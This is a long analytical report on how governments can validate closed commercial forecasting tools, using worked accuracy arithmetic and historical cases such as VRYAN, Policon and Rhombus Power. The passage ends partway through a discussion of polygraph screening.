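# Validating closed proprietary predictive tools before governments act on them

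## What closed predictive tools are and why they are hard to check

A closed predictive tool, or closed tool, is software that forecasts events or draws conclusions about people and places. The buyer cannot inspect its code, training data or internal workings. Governments buy such tools for early warning of coups, wars and riots, and to process more reports than their analysts could read. Validation means gathering evidence that a tool is accurate enough for one stated use. An agency can begin validating an open tool by reading the code and rerunning the developer's tests. If the tool is closed, the agency has only the vendor's claims and the tool's outputs, and must arrange any further evidence itself.

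### Tools now on sale

Seerist, a company in Reston, Virginia, sells one of the better documented closed predictive tools. The software takes in more than 200,000 news and social media reports a day, in over 100 languages, according to Seerist's *A Case Study in Forecasting Global Unrest and Instability*. It uses them to produce a stability score for every country, region and city, updated every 15 minutes. In the sample for mid-May 2026 in Seerist's *PulseAI*, Ukraine scored 40.8 and the Philippines, which is calmer, scored 53.5. The scores start from the risk ratings of Control Risks, a consultancy, and move up or down with events. Seerist (2026) reports more than 500 customers, including over 50 government agencies. Seerist (2025) announced agreements with a US military service and a US military command but named neither.

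The company calls the method auditable, meaning that a user can trace a change in the score back to unrest, crime or some other factor. This helps an analyst who wants to know why Colombia's score worsened last month, but it doesn't show that worsening scores tend to come before trouble.

Redpoint Advisors, an American intelligence firm, launched its tool Rift in late October 2026. Rift analyses a wide range of local data to estimate a country's risk of conflict and protests, according to Intelligence Online's *IA prédictive* (2026). The firm is courting US federal agencies and large companies.

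Red Horizon, a subscription service that the company Anadyr Horizon launched in May 2026, simulates crises that its clients describe. Software agents stand in for governments and other actors and react to one another's moves. The client receives a set of escalation pathways and the moments at which a decision could still matter. Anadyr Horizon offers the service to a limited set of government and enterprise clients. It will not reveal the data it used to train its simulated world leaders, according to the news site BriefGlance's *AI's Crystal Ball*.

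Anadyr Horizon also says the system predicted the core dynamics of Russia's invasion of Ukraine 75 days ahead "in controlled simulations". That phrase leaves open when the simulations ran. A prediction made in December 2021 would be impressive, but a simulation run years later and set to start before the invasion would be much weaker evidence, because knowledge of what happened could already have influenced the software or its designers.

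### What comes out, and when the truth arrives

How hard a tool is to check depends a good deal on what kind of answer it gives.

Some tools give the probability of a future event. The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026) reports that a forecasting system from RAND, an American think-tank, put the chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026 at 20%. We will know by then whether this happened, at least if everyone agrees beforehand on what counts as a replacement. But one outcome is weak evidence of the forecast's accuracy, because the forecast gave the regime an 80% chance of surviving, and events with a 20% chance do happen. Judging the system takes a fairly large number of such forecasts. Even if 100 unrelated events each truly had a 20% chance, the number that happened could easily be anything from 12 to 28.

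Other tools raise an alarm or rank cases by risk. Imagine a tool that each quarter flags which of 160 countries will have a coup attempt within three months. (The tool and all its numbers are invented.) Every flag can be checked after three months, and so can every unflagged country, provided somebody recorded those too. But with perhaps eight coup attempts a year worldwide, an agency needs several years to learn what share of them the tool catches. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) lists this rarity among the main obstacles to building such tools, since a model has few past cases to learn from. A government that acts on an alarm may also prevent the coup, which makes the alarm look false.

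A score such as Seerist's gives a ranking but doesn't specify an event. Events in Colombia can't prove a stability score of 47.5 right or wrong until someone says what that score is supposed to predict. Red Horizon's pathways are similarly hard to check, because a simulator that produces many pathways will probably produce one that resembles what later happened. A buyer therefore needs to know how likely the system rated that pathway and how many others it produced.

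The remaining kind of output is an inference about the present, such as "this person is a courier for an armed group". Project Maven, a US military program that uses software from the company Palantir, has come to do something like this. The Nation (2026) reported that it combines news feeds, government records and social media accounts to work out the habits, family ties and political views of potential adversaries, and that combat units could use the results in lethal operations. Such an inference is already true or false, but there is no set date for finding out which. The answer may come from a capture, a seized phone or an informant, years later or never. An agency also investigates the people the tool flagged and seldom looks at the others, so couriers the tool missed tend to stay undetected. If the agency kills a suspect, it may destroy the best evidence that the inference was wrong.

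### The double black box

Customers who compare notes and reviewers who run tests often catch faults in ordinary products. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box* and a 2025 book of the same name, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that AI in national security escapes much of this scrutiny. She calls the problem the "double black box". One box is the AI itself, because it is hard to see how it got from data to answer. The other is the secrecy around national security decisions.

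Vendors make closed predictive tools harder to check, because trade secrecy hides even the parts a person could read, such as the list of training data or the results of past tests. Companies could also "misrepresent the efficacy and reliability of their systems", according to a passage from Deeks's book quoted in Patel's (2025) review, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*.

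Each layer of secrecy blocks different checks. The vendor's secrecy makes it hard for the agency's own lawyers to trace what data a contractor used and tell whether anyone collected it unlawfully. It also hampers journalists, because the Freedom of Information Act, which lets Americans request federal records, does not apply to contractors, as Deeks notes in the Miller Center's book excerpt *Losing public law values*. The public generally does not know what the contracts contain. Outside researchers might otherwise rerun the model and publish its errors, but they do not have access to it.

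Classification hides how the government uses the tool. Legislators may not learn that an AI tool contributed to a key intelligence report, so they do not know to ask about it. Even when the relevant committees get access, they have had persistent trouble understanding technically complex programs. Courts see few such cases, and judges tend to defer to the executive. Classification can also prevent an agency from telling the vendor which forecasts failed, so the vendor cannot correct them or warn its other customers.

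Patel is less inclined to see the outer box as unavoidable. Congress has already required the government to review secret surveillance-court opinions for release, and the public learned a good deal from them about long-hidden programs. An October 2024 national security memorandum required agencies to keep annual inventories of their high-impact AI systems, and Patel suggests publishing unclassified summaries. That would help with oversight but less with accuracy, because people can know that a tool exists without knowing how often it is wrong.

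For now, most of the checking falls to the agency that wants to use the tool, and agencies are not always well placed to do it. Staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert body created by Congress, interviewed many officials who freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts. All the major national security agencies had appointed chief AI officers by mid-2025, but these officers are responsible for promoting AI as well as making sure it is well tested.

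Much of Deeks's worry concerns law and accountability, where it matters how a system reached its answer. Whether the answers are any good is a narrower question, and an agency can make a lot of progress on it without seeing the tool's inner workings. For that, the agency needs the tool's outputs, a record of when it received them, and the outcomes.

### The measures of accuracy

Suppose the coup tool runs for a year and produces a forecast for each of 160 countries every quarter, or 640 forecasts in all. Coup attempts occur in eight of the 640 country-quarters.

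| | Coup attempt | No coup attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool raised a flag | 6 (hits) | 63 (false alarms) | 69 |
| Tool raised no flag | 2 (misses) | 569 (correctly unflagged) | 571 |
| Total | 8 | 632 | 640 |

The base rate is the share of cases the tool judges in which the event occurs, here 8 of 640, or 1.25%. Sensitivity is the share of events that the tool flags, here 6 of 8, or 75%. Specificity is the share of non-events that it leaves unflagged, here 569 of 632, or 90%. Precision is the figure that matters most to someone who has just received an alarm. It is the share of alarms that are correct, here 6 of 69, or about 9%.

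A salesperson could truthfully describe this tool as 90% accurate, since it judged 575 of the 640 cases correctly. An official who hears that and then sees a country flagged may well think a coup attempt there is 90% likely, when the actual chance is one in eleven or twelve. Coup attempts are so rare that even a decent tool, if it wrongly flags 10% of the countries without one, produces far more false alarms than correct warnings.

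A baseline is a simple or existing method that the tool has to beat. Here, a baseline that never flags anything would be right 632 times out of 640, or almost 99% of the time, without giving any warnings. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to rare events. Seerist, a vendor, acknowledges the problem in an undated blog post. It discusses another product's claim to predict crime patterns with 90% accuracy, and compares forecasting a week of crime in high-crime areas to "predicting there will be fish in the ocean". By the same reasoning, Seerist grants that rating Somalia unstable and Sweden stable tells people nothing new. The test of any such tool is whether it detects changes that a list of last year's trouble spots would miss.

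Most tools compute a score for each case and raise a flag when the score passes a threshold. With a higher threshold, the coup tool might give only 16 flags, 4 of them right. Precision would rise to 25%, but sensitivity would fall to 50%. A vendor can therefore improve either figure by changing the threshold, at the expense of the other, so neither means much alone. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the tool scores a random event above a random non-event, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But AUC doesn't depend on the base rate either, so when events are rare, a tool with a high AUC can still give far more false alarms than correct flags.

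For tools that state probabilities there is also calibration, the agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated tool gives 20%, about a fifth occur. Calibration isn't sufficient either. A tool that gave every country a 1.25% chance every quarter would be perfectly calibrated over the year above and could not tell Sweden from Somalia. (The Brier score and the skill score, which grade probabilities in a single number, belong with the forward test.)

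A back-test runs the tool on past events whose outcomes are already known, while a forward test scores forecasts recorded before the outcomes were known. Seerist's headline figure comes from a back-test. An unnamed third party looked at past protests, coups and other violence in remote parts of Africa, and found that the models gave "pre-indicators" of these events with 70% accuracy. This most likely means that warning signs came before 70% of the events, which would make the figure a sensitivity. A tool that flagged every district every day would score 100% on that measure, and the case study gives no count of false alarms.

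### The cost of saying no

Refusing every closed tool would also be a mistake, and probably a bigger one than it was a few years ago. In April 2025 Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that no AI system could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints, but they also pointed to promising cases, such as the company Rhombus Power, which reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine accurately. AI forecasters now rank with the best humans in open forecasting contests. Those results don't show that Seerist, Rift or Red Horizon work, because these are different systems doing different jobs. But the belief that machines can't forecast politics is no longer a good reason to reject a product without testing it.

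The coup tool's alarms are wrong eleven times out of twelve, and an ambassador who evacuated staff at every flag would soon start ignoring them. But the same 69 flags could help a team that has time to look closely at 69 country-quarters a year. Picking at random, the team would catch fewer than one of the eight coup attempts. With the tool it catches six. No real team picks at random, so the fair comparison is with the analysts' own list of 69. If that list would have caught four attempts, an agency that rejected the tool would miss two more a year, and if it would have caught seven, an agency that relied on the tool would miss one more. The agency cannot tell which is the case from the brochure or from a general suspicion of black boxes.

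An agency checking a closed tool begins with the record of governments that have already relied on secret models. It then restates the sales claim so that a test could refute it, works out how far to discount the vendor's figures, and writes the access it needs into the contract. Next it puts the tool through a forward test, a sealed evaluation if neither side will show the other its secrets, deliberate attempts to make it fail, and a trial with working analysts. The agency can then decide whether to act on the output, and it has to check again whenever the tool or the world changes.

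## Secret and proprietary models that governments relied on

Intelligence services used secret predictive models decades before today's AI boom, and five cases are documented well enough to study. In each case, officials received conclusions from a system that they could not or did not examine, and somebody assured them that it worked. Some of the models were not closed tools in the strict sense, because the KGB wrote its own and the CIA paid academics to build another.

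### VRYAN, the KGB's model of a nuclear attack

In the early 1980s a special unit of the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence and security service, ran a computer program called VRYAN, a Russian abbreviation for "sudden nuclear missile attack." The fullest account in English is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government declassified in 2015. The Board read hundreds of documents and interviewed American and British officials.

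The program measured what Soviet strategists called the "correlation of forces", the overall balance of strength between the two sides. It was supposed to warn the leadership if the Soviet Union fell so far behind that striking first might be justified. According to Nate Jones's *Able Archer 83* (2016), which reprints the Board's report, the program used some 40,000 weighted elements, drawn from the military, political and economic factors that the KGB thought had decided the Second World War. It scored Soviet strength relative to American strength, which was fixed at 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 but preferred 70. Anything under 40 counted as dangerously inferior, and by 1984 the score had reportedly dropped to 45.

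This score measured weakness, but the leadership needed to know the risk of an attack. The program's designers assumed that weakness led to that risk, and they could have tested the assumption on their own country's history. In the early 1960s the United States had many times more nuclear warheads than the Soviet Union and a much larger economy, so the program would presumably have put Soviet strength well below 40, yet no attack came. This back-test would have shown that a low score could persist for years without an attack, and it required no spies in Washington. It could not have proved the country safe in 1983, because American intentions might have changed. Nothing in the declassified record suggests that anyone ran it.

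The incoming reports were also poor. The KGB ordered its officers abroad to give top priority to signs that NATO was preparing a surprise attack. An East German intelligence file from 1984 lists 292 such indicators. In London, officers had to count the lit windows at the Ministry of Defence and watch the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are unpaid. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later said that colleagues sent home alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then took the reports as confirmation. Headquarters could have discovered the officers' doubts fairly easily by asking them in private how likely they thought an attack was.

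In these years the Soviet government recalled reservists, expanded civil defence drills and shortened the time its missile submarines needed to get ready. In November 1983, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, it put air forces in Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Its reasons are less clear, and nobody has shown whether VRYAN's score had much to do with any of these actions.

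Historians also disagree about whether Soviet leaders were afraid. US intelligence estimates of May and August 1984 dismissed the idea and treated Soviet statements about the danger as propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded in 1990 that the fear had been genuine and that the estimates given to the president had understated the risk. Gordon Barrass, in *Able Archer 83: What Were the Soviets Thinking?* (2016), broadly agrees with the Board, as does Jones. Vojtech Mastny, in *How Able Was "Able Archer"?* (2009), and Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), disagree with it. Miles worked from the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies and found little sign that anyone in command expected an attack that November. He also argues that the KGB's warning system was far from fully working at the time. The answer depends largely on how far one trusts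 Gordievsky and other human sources over the files of allies whom Moscow may not have told everything. The most relevant Soviet files remain closed.

The dispute does not matter much for judging the model, because neither version contains any evidence that VRYAN could predict an American attack. If the leaders were frightened, the model was supporting a false alarm about nuclear war, and if they were calm, they were ignoring it.

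The Board's criticism of its own country's analysts applies to anyone reading the output of a closed tool. The American analysts had settled on one strongly worded interpretation and explained away the facts that didn't fit. The Board wanted them to set out each serious possibility, with separate weights for how likely it was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it.

### Policon and the CIA's 90 percent

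In October 1982 the CIA began using Policon, a commercial model of how political factions bargain. Its creator, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, was then a political scientist at the University of Rochester. Within five years CIA analysts had applied it to scores of issues in more than 30 countries, including how fully France would take part in the American missile defence program and whether a dispute over wage indexing could bring down the Italian government.

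The model takes its inputs from a country expert and doesn't process news reports or learn from past cases. The expert first places the possible outcomes on a scale. If the question is how much access a government will give a foreign navy to its ports, for example, 0 could mean none and 100 unlimited access. The expert then lists the factions with a stake in the decision and gives each one three numbers: the outcome it wants, how much power it has, and how much it cares about this issue compared with others (its salience). Multiplying power by salience gives the faction's weight.

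| Faction | Outcome it wants | Power | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalists | 10 | 40 | 95 | 3,800 |
| President | 20 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Ruling party | 50 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |
| Army | 80 | 80 | 90 | 7,200 |

The weights add up to 19,600. Counting up from the bottom of the scale, the nationalists and the president together have 8,800, which is less than half. Adding the ruling party takes the total past half, so the weighted median is 50. In a vote between 50 and any other option, with each faction backing the one closer to its own position, 50 would win. Policon then simulates rounds of bargaining in which each faction works out whether it would gain by pressing another to shift. Its forecast is the outcome at which their positions settle.

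If the expert misjudged how much the president cares, and the salience should have been 80, the president's weight rises to 8,000 and the total to 22,600. The nationalists and the president now have 11,800 between them, which is more than half, so the median drops from 50 to 20. Changing one judgement about one politician has changed the forecast from fairly generous access to very little. Any test of Policon therefore also tests the judgement of whoever supplied the numbers.

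Stanley Feder, a CIA political analyst, reported on the agency's experience in *Factions and Policon* (1987), an article in its classified in-house journal. Before anyone knew the outcomes, analysts wrote their usual forecasts, and the model produced its own from numbers that analysts had supplied. Policon was right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita has cited the figure ever since, along with Feder's observation that the model was often right when the experts who had supplied its numbers were wrong.

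That is much better evidence than most closed tools can offer, but the 90% is only the share of issues on which the general forecast proved right. Analysts had chosen the issues, usually with a decision already in view and the main players known. Policon did not have to detect that a crisis was coming, so the figure can't be read as its sensitivity for coups or wars. The analysts' traditional forecasts also scored well, which suggests that many of the questions were not very hard. Policon's advantage was precision. In Feder's image of a shooting target, both methods generally hit the target, but Policon hit the bull's-eye about twice as often. CIA staff who favoured the method did the scoring, and they may have been generous in deciding after the fact what counted as a bull's-eye.

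The CIA kept using the approach and built its own version, called Factions. Outsiders had to find other ways to check it. Bueno de Mesquita made that easier than most vendors do by publishing much of his theory and some of his forecasts. In a 1984 article, he named Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani as the men likely to lead Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini. They did so after Khomeini died in 1989, which is impressive, but this is a single forecast.

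Robert Thomson and colleagues ran a larger test in *The European Union Decides* (2006). They asked experts for positions, power and salience on more than 160 disputed points in EU legislation, then compared the predictions of several models, including a version of Bueno de Mesquita's, with what the EU decided. A simple weighted average of the positions did better than most of the elaborate models, including his. (In the port example the average is about 46, and correcting the president's salience moves it only to 42, so it is also less sensitive to a single bad judgement.) Bueno de Mesquita replied in 2011 with a new model and reported that it did better than its competitors in most tests on the same EU data. He argued that the new model did best where politics was more coercive, and EU lawmaking is less coercive than the succession in Iran.

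*Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* (2011), by Jason Scholz and two Australian defence colleagues, reconstructs the original model from publications that left out or obscured important steps. Its results came close to the published ones, but a government customer shouldn't have to wait almost 30 years for a reconstruction.

The CIA could have made the most useful check of Policon in 1983 without seeing any code. It already had the experts' numbers, so it could have calculated their weighted average for each issue and scored that alongside Policon's forecasts. This would have shown whether the secret part of the product contributed anything. Perhaps most of the benefit came from making analysts write down who wanted what, and how badly. That would have been useful, but the agency could have done it without the model.

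### The State Failure Task Force

In 1994, at Vice President Al Gore's request, the CIA began paying a group of academics to work out which countries were likely to collapse. The group, called the State Failure Task Force, defined failure broadly, to cover revolutionary and ethnic wars, mass killings by governments, and violent or disruptive changes of regime. It narrowed hundreds of candidate measures down to three for its model: infant mortality, openness to trade and level of democracy. The group reported that the model correctly classified about two-thirds of cases, both failures and non-failures, two years ahead.

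Gary King and Langche Zeng published the first independent evaluation of the work, *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*, in 2001. They called the data the best in existence on the subject, but they found that the group's forecast probabilities were much too high and that the group had overstated how well the model performed.

Both faults come from how the task force chose its sample. Because failures are rare, it matched each one with about three stable countries instead of studying every country in every year. Medical researchers do the same when they compare patients with healthy people, and it is an efficient way to find risk factors. But it makes failures about a quarter of the sample, when the real rate is perhaps 1 or 2 percent a year. A model fitted to such a sample overestimates the probability of failure unless someone corrects for the sampling.

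The correction converts the model's probability to odds, multiplies them by the odds of failure in the real world, and divides by the odds of failure in the sample. Suppose the model gives a country a 50% chance of failing, or odds of 1 to 1. With a base rate of 2%, the real-world odds are 1 to 49, while the odds in the sample are 1 to 3. The corrected odds are therefore 3 to 49, a probability of about 6%, so an official who relied on the 50% figure would have overestimated the risk by a factor of more than eight.

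The sampling flatters the accuracy figure in much the same way. Take a sample of 100 failures and 300 stable cases, and a model that gets two-thirds of each right. It flags 67 of the failures and 100 of the stable cases, so 40% of its alarms are correct. In the real world, 100 failures come with around 4,900 stable cases. The same model would again flag 67 failures, but now with about 1,630 false alarms, and its precision would fall to about 4%. Sensitivity and specificity haven't changed at all. (Reported accuracy also tends to shrink for other reasons, which belong with the discussion of vendors' figures.)

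King and Zeng also corrected the probabilities and refitted the data with a type of neural network, a flexible statistical model. This model forecast better than even the corrected versions of the task force's own models, but King and Zeng still described the whole effort as highly uncertain.

The CIA kept funding the group, which later became the Political Instability Task Force. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), by Jack Goldstone and colleagues, describes its newer model. This model also uses only a few measures, chiefly regime type, and it distinguished countries that became unstable from those that did not with over 80% accuracy two years ahead. Goldstone and colleagues also tested it on years they had left out when fitting it. That is a clear improvement, but if 2% of cases lead to instability, a model that correctly classifies 80% of both the stable and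 unstable cases would still be right in only about one alarm in 13.

An independent statistician with a description of the sampling could have caught the original problem in an afternoon. The task force published that description and its data, so two outsiders were able to find and fix the mistake. A vendor who made the same mistake today and kept the sampling secret could sincerely claim for years that its model was "two-thirds accurate".

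### Dennis Montgomery and the hidden messages

In 2003 Dennis Montgomery, a software developer at a Nevada company called eTreppid, told the CIA that he could read secret messages in the broadcasts of Al Jazeera, the Qatari television network. He claimed that al-Qaeda was hiding barcodes in the picture and that his software turned them into flight numbers and map coordinates. James Risen, a reporter, tells the story at length in *Pay Any Price* (2014), as does Aram Roston in *The Man Who Conned the Pentagon* (2010).

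Officials in the CIA's science and technology branch took the messages seriously, and their reports reached the White House. On 21 December 2003 the government raised the national terrorism alert to orange, its second-highest level. Air France cancelled six flights between Paris and Los Angeles over Christmas at the US government's request, and other foreign flights were held back or turned around in the following weeks.

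The absence of an attack could not refute the warning, because officials who had grounded the flights could believe they had prevented one. The French were unhappy about their grounded aircraft and wanted to know where the warning had come from. A French technology company examined the broadcasts to check whether the method could work at all. It found that the pictures did not contain enough pixels to hold the barcodes, so the messages could not have been there.

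The CIA quietly dropped the material, but other parts of the government did not. *Hiding Details of Dubious Deal, U.S. Invokes National Security* (Risen and Eric Lichtblau, 2011) reports that the Air Force awarded a contract of about $3 million in 2009 to another company that was using Montgomery's technology. It puts the total value of government contracts for Montgomery and his associates at more than $20 million. The Justice Department meanwhile invoked state secrets to keep details out of a lawsuit between Montgomery and his former business partner. The secrecy was meant to keep information from terrorists, but it also prevented the next buyer from learning of a known failure, much as one would expect from Deeks's double black box.

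Former colleagues have also accused Montgomery of faking demonstrations of other software for visiting officials. He denies fraud and says that his software worked. He sued Risen for libel, but a federal judge ruled against him in 2016, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2017. Montgomery had to offer evidence that Risen's account was false, but he never produced the software, which was the obvious evidence. The courts did not find that he had committed a hoax.

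The CIA could have tested Montgomery's software in an afternoon by giving him unlabeled recordings of Al Jazeera, old game shows, and Al Jazeera footage with the picture subtly scrambled. If the software had found flight numbers in the game shows, the agency would have known before Christmas that it didn't work. (The discussion of red-teaming returns to tests with altered inputs.) The agency could also have had its own engineers count the pixels. Neither check would have required Montgomery to reveal his trade secrets.

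### Rhombus Power and the invasion of Ukraine

Rhombus Power, a company in Palo Alto, California, is the only one of these five still selling predictions, so it is the one buyers most need established facts about. Its best-known claim, that it predicted Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine, has circulated in several forms.

Bajak (2024), in the Associated Press story *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, reported that Rhombus predicted the invasion with 80% certainty four months ahead for an unnamed US government client. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump's Defense Department* (2025) applied the 80% certainty to when the invasion would begin, and said the prediction was accurate to within a day. It also said the company had tracked military movements and soldiers' spending habits. *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors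 for a Firm Selling 'Predictive' AI*, published by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight on 29 October 2026, adds two more versions from Anshu Roy, the chief executive. Roy said the platform forecast the attack "months in advance almost to the day", and in a letter to Ukraine's defence minister he called the forecast "accurate within 12 hours".

Forecasting the invasion and naming its date are quite different achievements. Giving an 80% chance of war in late October 2021, four months ahead, would have been a good forecast, though US intelligence officials had already briefed President Biden that autumn on what looked like plans for a large attack. Naming the exact day that far ahead would have been astonishing. Even in mid-February, when satellite images showed the Russian army assembling, US officials were reportedly expecting the attack on the 16th, eight days too early. A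 correct date given on 22 February, two days before the invasion, would have been of little use.

By then, open sources also pointed to an invasion. A public question on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where volunteers pool their estimates, asked whether more than 50,000 Russian troops would enter Ukraine. The crowd's recorded forecasts begin in December 2021 and end at 89%. That final estimate came much later than October, so it doesn't diminish an 80% forecast made four months ahead. Still, because of it, any credit Rhombus deserves depends on when it made its forecast and what it predicted between then and the invasion. A time-stamped copy from the client's files would establish both, but neither the company nor the client seems to have published one.

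Roy also said in a 2025 podcast interview, which The New Republic reported, that Ambient, the company's forecasting product, made roughly 32,000 predictions in 2023 and that about 25,000 of them were accurate. On its own, that 78% accuracy rate is close to meaningless. It would be extraordinary if most of the predictions were like "North Korea will launch a missile this Tuesday", but if most were yes-or-no questions about rare events, always answering no would have scored higher. As with Red Horizon's pathways, a few of so many forecasts are bound to look uncanny in hindsight, and a company will naturally choose those to mention to a defence minister.

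Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, wrote that Rhombus's AI was helping US Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear forces, to warn officials about movements of nuclear-armed missiles that had often escaped detection. She disclosed in the same sentence that she advised the company. Her statement is evidence that a command used the tool, but it doesn't include the number of missed movements or false alarms. According to emails that the Project On Government Oversight reviewed, Roy also asked her to help get full funding from Special Operations Command and suggested that she talk to its commander.

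The investigation's main finding is that Rhombus often failed to deliver what it advertised. The evidence comes from former employees, government officials, emails and the military's own assessments. The records also show that military officials warned Rhombus personnel, including Roy, several times to stop going around the official contracting channels. Staff at one or more commands believed that the company was using its friendships with senior leaders to cover for product failures, but their belief is weaker evidence than the assessments. The finding that Rhombus "often failed to deliver" is broad and doesn't translate into an error rate, because a product can arrive late or lack promised features and still forecast well.

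In the summer of 2026 a former vice president sued Rhombus, accusing it of failing to report foreign contacts and of mishandling classified information to "falsely inflate" what its products could do. The products work from open sources, and Rhombus sells them overseas. If the accusation is true, a foreign buyer watching a demonstration might have credited the software with a finding that came from American spies. A Rhombus spokesperson told the Project On Government Oversight that an outside law firm had investigated and found no evidence to corroborate the accusation.

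The government kept buying from Rhombus, which has a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and has won a multiyear foreign military sale that American taxpayers are financing. Some military users had evidently assessed the product and been disappointed, so the lack of an earlier check may not have been the problem. Their assessments competed with introductions from retired generals and a striking story about Ukraine. A commander who had first asked for the October 2021 forecast, and for the other forecasts the system made that month, would have had firmer evidence to weigh against the story.

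### Real-time tests and testimonials

| Case | Forecasts on record before the outcome | Who compared them with events | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRYAN | Scores, with no stated event | Nobody known | None |
| Policon | Yes | CIA staff, in real time | Analysts' own forecasts |
| State Failure Task Force | Back-test at first | King and Zeng, from published data | Rival statistical models |
| Montgomery | Flight numbers, but officials grounded the flights | Nobody could; French engineers tested the method instead | None |
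| Rhombus Power | The company says so | The company; military users assessed the product | None published |

Only Policon, a commercial product, went through a documented real-time comparison with a baseline, which the CIA ran in the early 1980s. The comparison took few resources. Analysts recorded their own expectations alongside the model's forecasts, and someone later checked both against what happened. This testing helps explain why Policon's reputation has held up best, although later tests weakened it somewhat.

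The task force initially had no such test, but it had published enough for outsiders to repeat its work. That proved a fair substitute, and a closed tool cannot offer it. Montgomery and Rhombus reached senior officials largely through demonstrations, stories and the confidence of people those officials trusted. Engineers showed that Montgomery's messages could not exist, whereas Rhombus may well have made a good forecast in 2021. But the officials who bought from Rhombus because of the Ukraine story were no better able to check its claim than the officials who grounded the Air France flights were to check Montgomery's.

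VRYAN was never tested, and no user is known to have been satisfied with it. Like Seerist's stability scores, its score of 45 did not predict a specific event, so officials in Moscow could not have tested it even if they had kept careful records.

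## Turning a sales claim into a statement that can be tested

The claim "predicts coups with 90% accuracy" is too vague to test, even though it names an event and a success rate, which VRYAN's score of 45 did not. The 90% could be the tool's sensitivity, its precision or its overall accuracy, and the words "coup" and "predicts" are just as vague. Before any test, the agency and the vendor have to agree on the event, the source they will use to decide whether it happened, the area, the time horizon, the form of the forecast, the decision the forecast will inform and the baseline.

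### Deciding what counts as a coup

Even specialists disagree about which events are coups. For *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne merged 14 earlier lists into 2,141 candidate events. They investigated 1,259 individually and found that about 810 either did not fit their definition or could not be confirmed. In 167 cases nobody had openly challenged the leader, and most of these were plots or rumours. Another 153 were rebel offensives, and 43 were popular protests. The original compilers mostly had reasons for including these events, but a vendor who can choose a definition afterwards has hundreds of extra chances to be right.

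Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to unseat the sitting executive. It succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne leave out plots partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, counts 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. VOA's *Coups in Africa* (2023) reports that Powell and Thyne's list had only 492 successful and failed attempts combined from 1950 to October 2023. The different periods explain only part of that gap. The same flags would probably match more events on the longer list, so the parties have to name one list in advance.

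They also have to say which version of the list they mean, because the lists change. One update to the Cline Center's data added 94 events, and an earlier one downgraded an attempted coup in Brazil to a conspiracy, according to the Illinois Data Bank, which hosts the data. The Cline Center later withdrew all the files for one version because it had wrongly labelled one event a conspiracy.

On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger's capital fought forces loyal to the ruling junta for several hours. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) called this an "apparent attempt to seize power". It was a coup attempt if the soldiers wanted to remove the junta's leader, and a mutiny if they only wanted better pay. A vendor would prefer whichever label matched its forecast. Powell and Thyne tentatively added the event to their list the same day, and warned of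 substantial revisions to the whole list in the coming weeks. A workable rule is to use the list as it stands 60 days after the quarter ends, and to send disputed cases to a few named experts who have not seen the forecasts.

An academic definition may also not suit the agency's decision. An embassy planning an evacuation cares about fighting in the capital, but many coups are bloodless, and a rebel advance on the capital can be very dangerous without being a coup. If the agency needs warning of street fighting, it should define the event that way and accept that deciding whether it happened will take more work.

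### From 90% accuracy to 5.4% precision

The earlier example had eight attempts in the coup tool's 640 country-quarters, which would be an unusually bad year. VOA reports 14 attempts between 2020 and October 2023 in Africa, where most recent coups have happened, so four a year worldwide is more realistic.

Suppose the vendor's 90% is true of both sensitivity and specificity, which is a generous reading. The tool then flags 90% of the 4 attempts, or 3.6, and wrongly flags 10% of the other 636 country-quarters, or 63.6. (The fractions are averages over many such years.)

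| | Coup attempt | No coup attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool raises a flag | 3.6 | 63.6 | 67.2 |
| Tool raises no flag | 0.4 | 572.4 | 572.8 |
| Total | 4 | 636 | 640 |

Precision is 3.6 divided by 67.2, or 5.4%. The tool classifies 576 of the 640 cases correctly, so its overall accuracy is also 90%. Someone who always answered "no" would be right in 636 cases, or 99.4%.

The tool is still informative. A flag raises the chance of an attempt from the base rate of 0.6% to 5.4%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 0.07%. But for 90% of flags to be correct while the tool caught the same 3.6 attempts a year, it could raise only two false alarms every five years. That would require a specificity of about 99.94%.

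The agreed statement should therefore set minimums for both precision and sensitivity. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) applies the same point to forecasts of war and recommends judging forecasts of rare events by precision and sensitivity together rather than by AUC.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, warned it about this arithmetic in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). At the time, the government was screening staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories with polygraphs (lie detectors). The report considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed a polygraph with an accuracy index (essentially AUC) of 0.90, which was better than the research supported.

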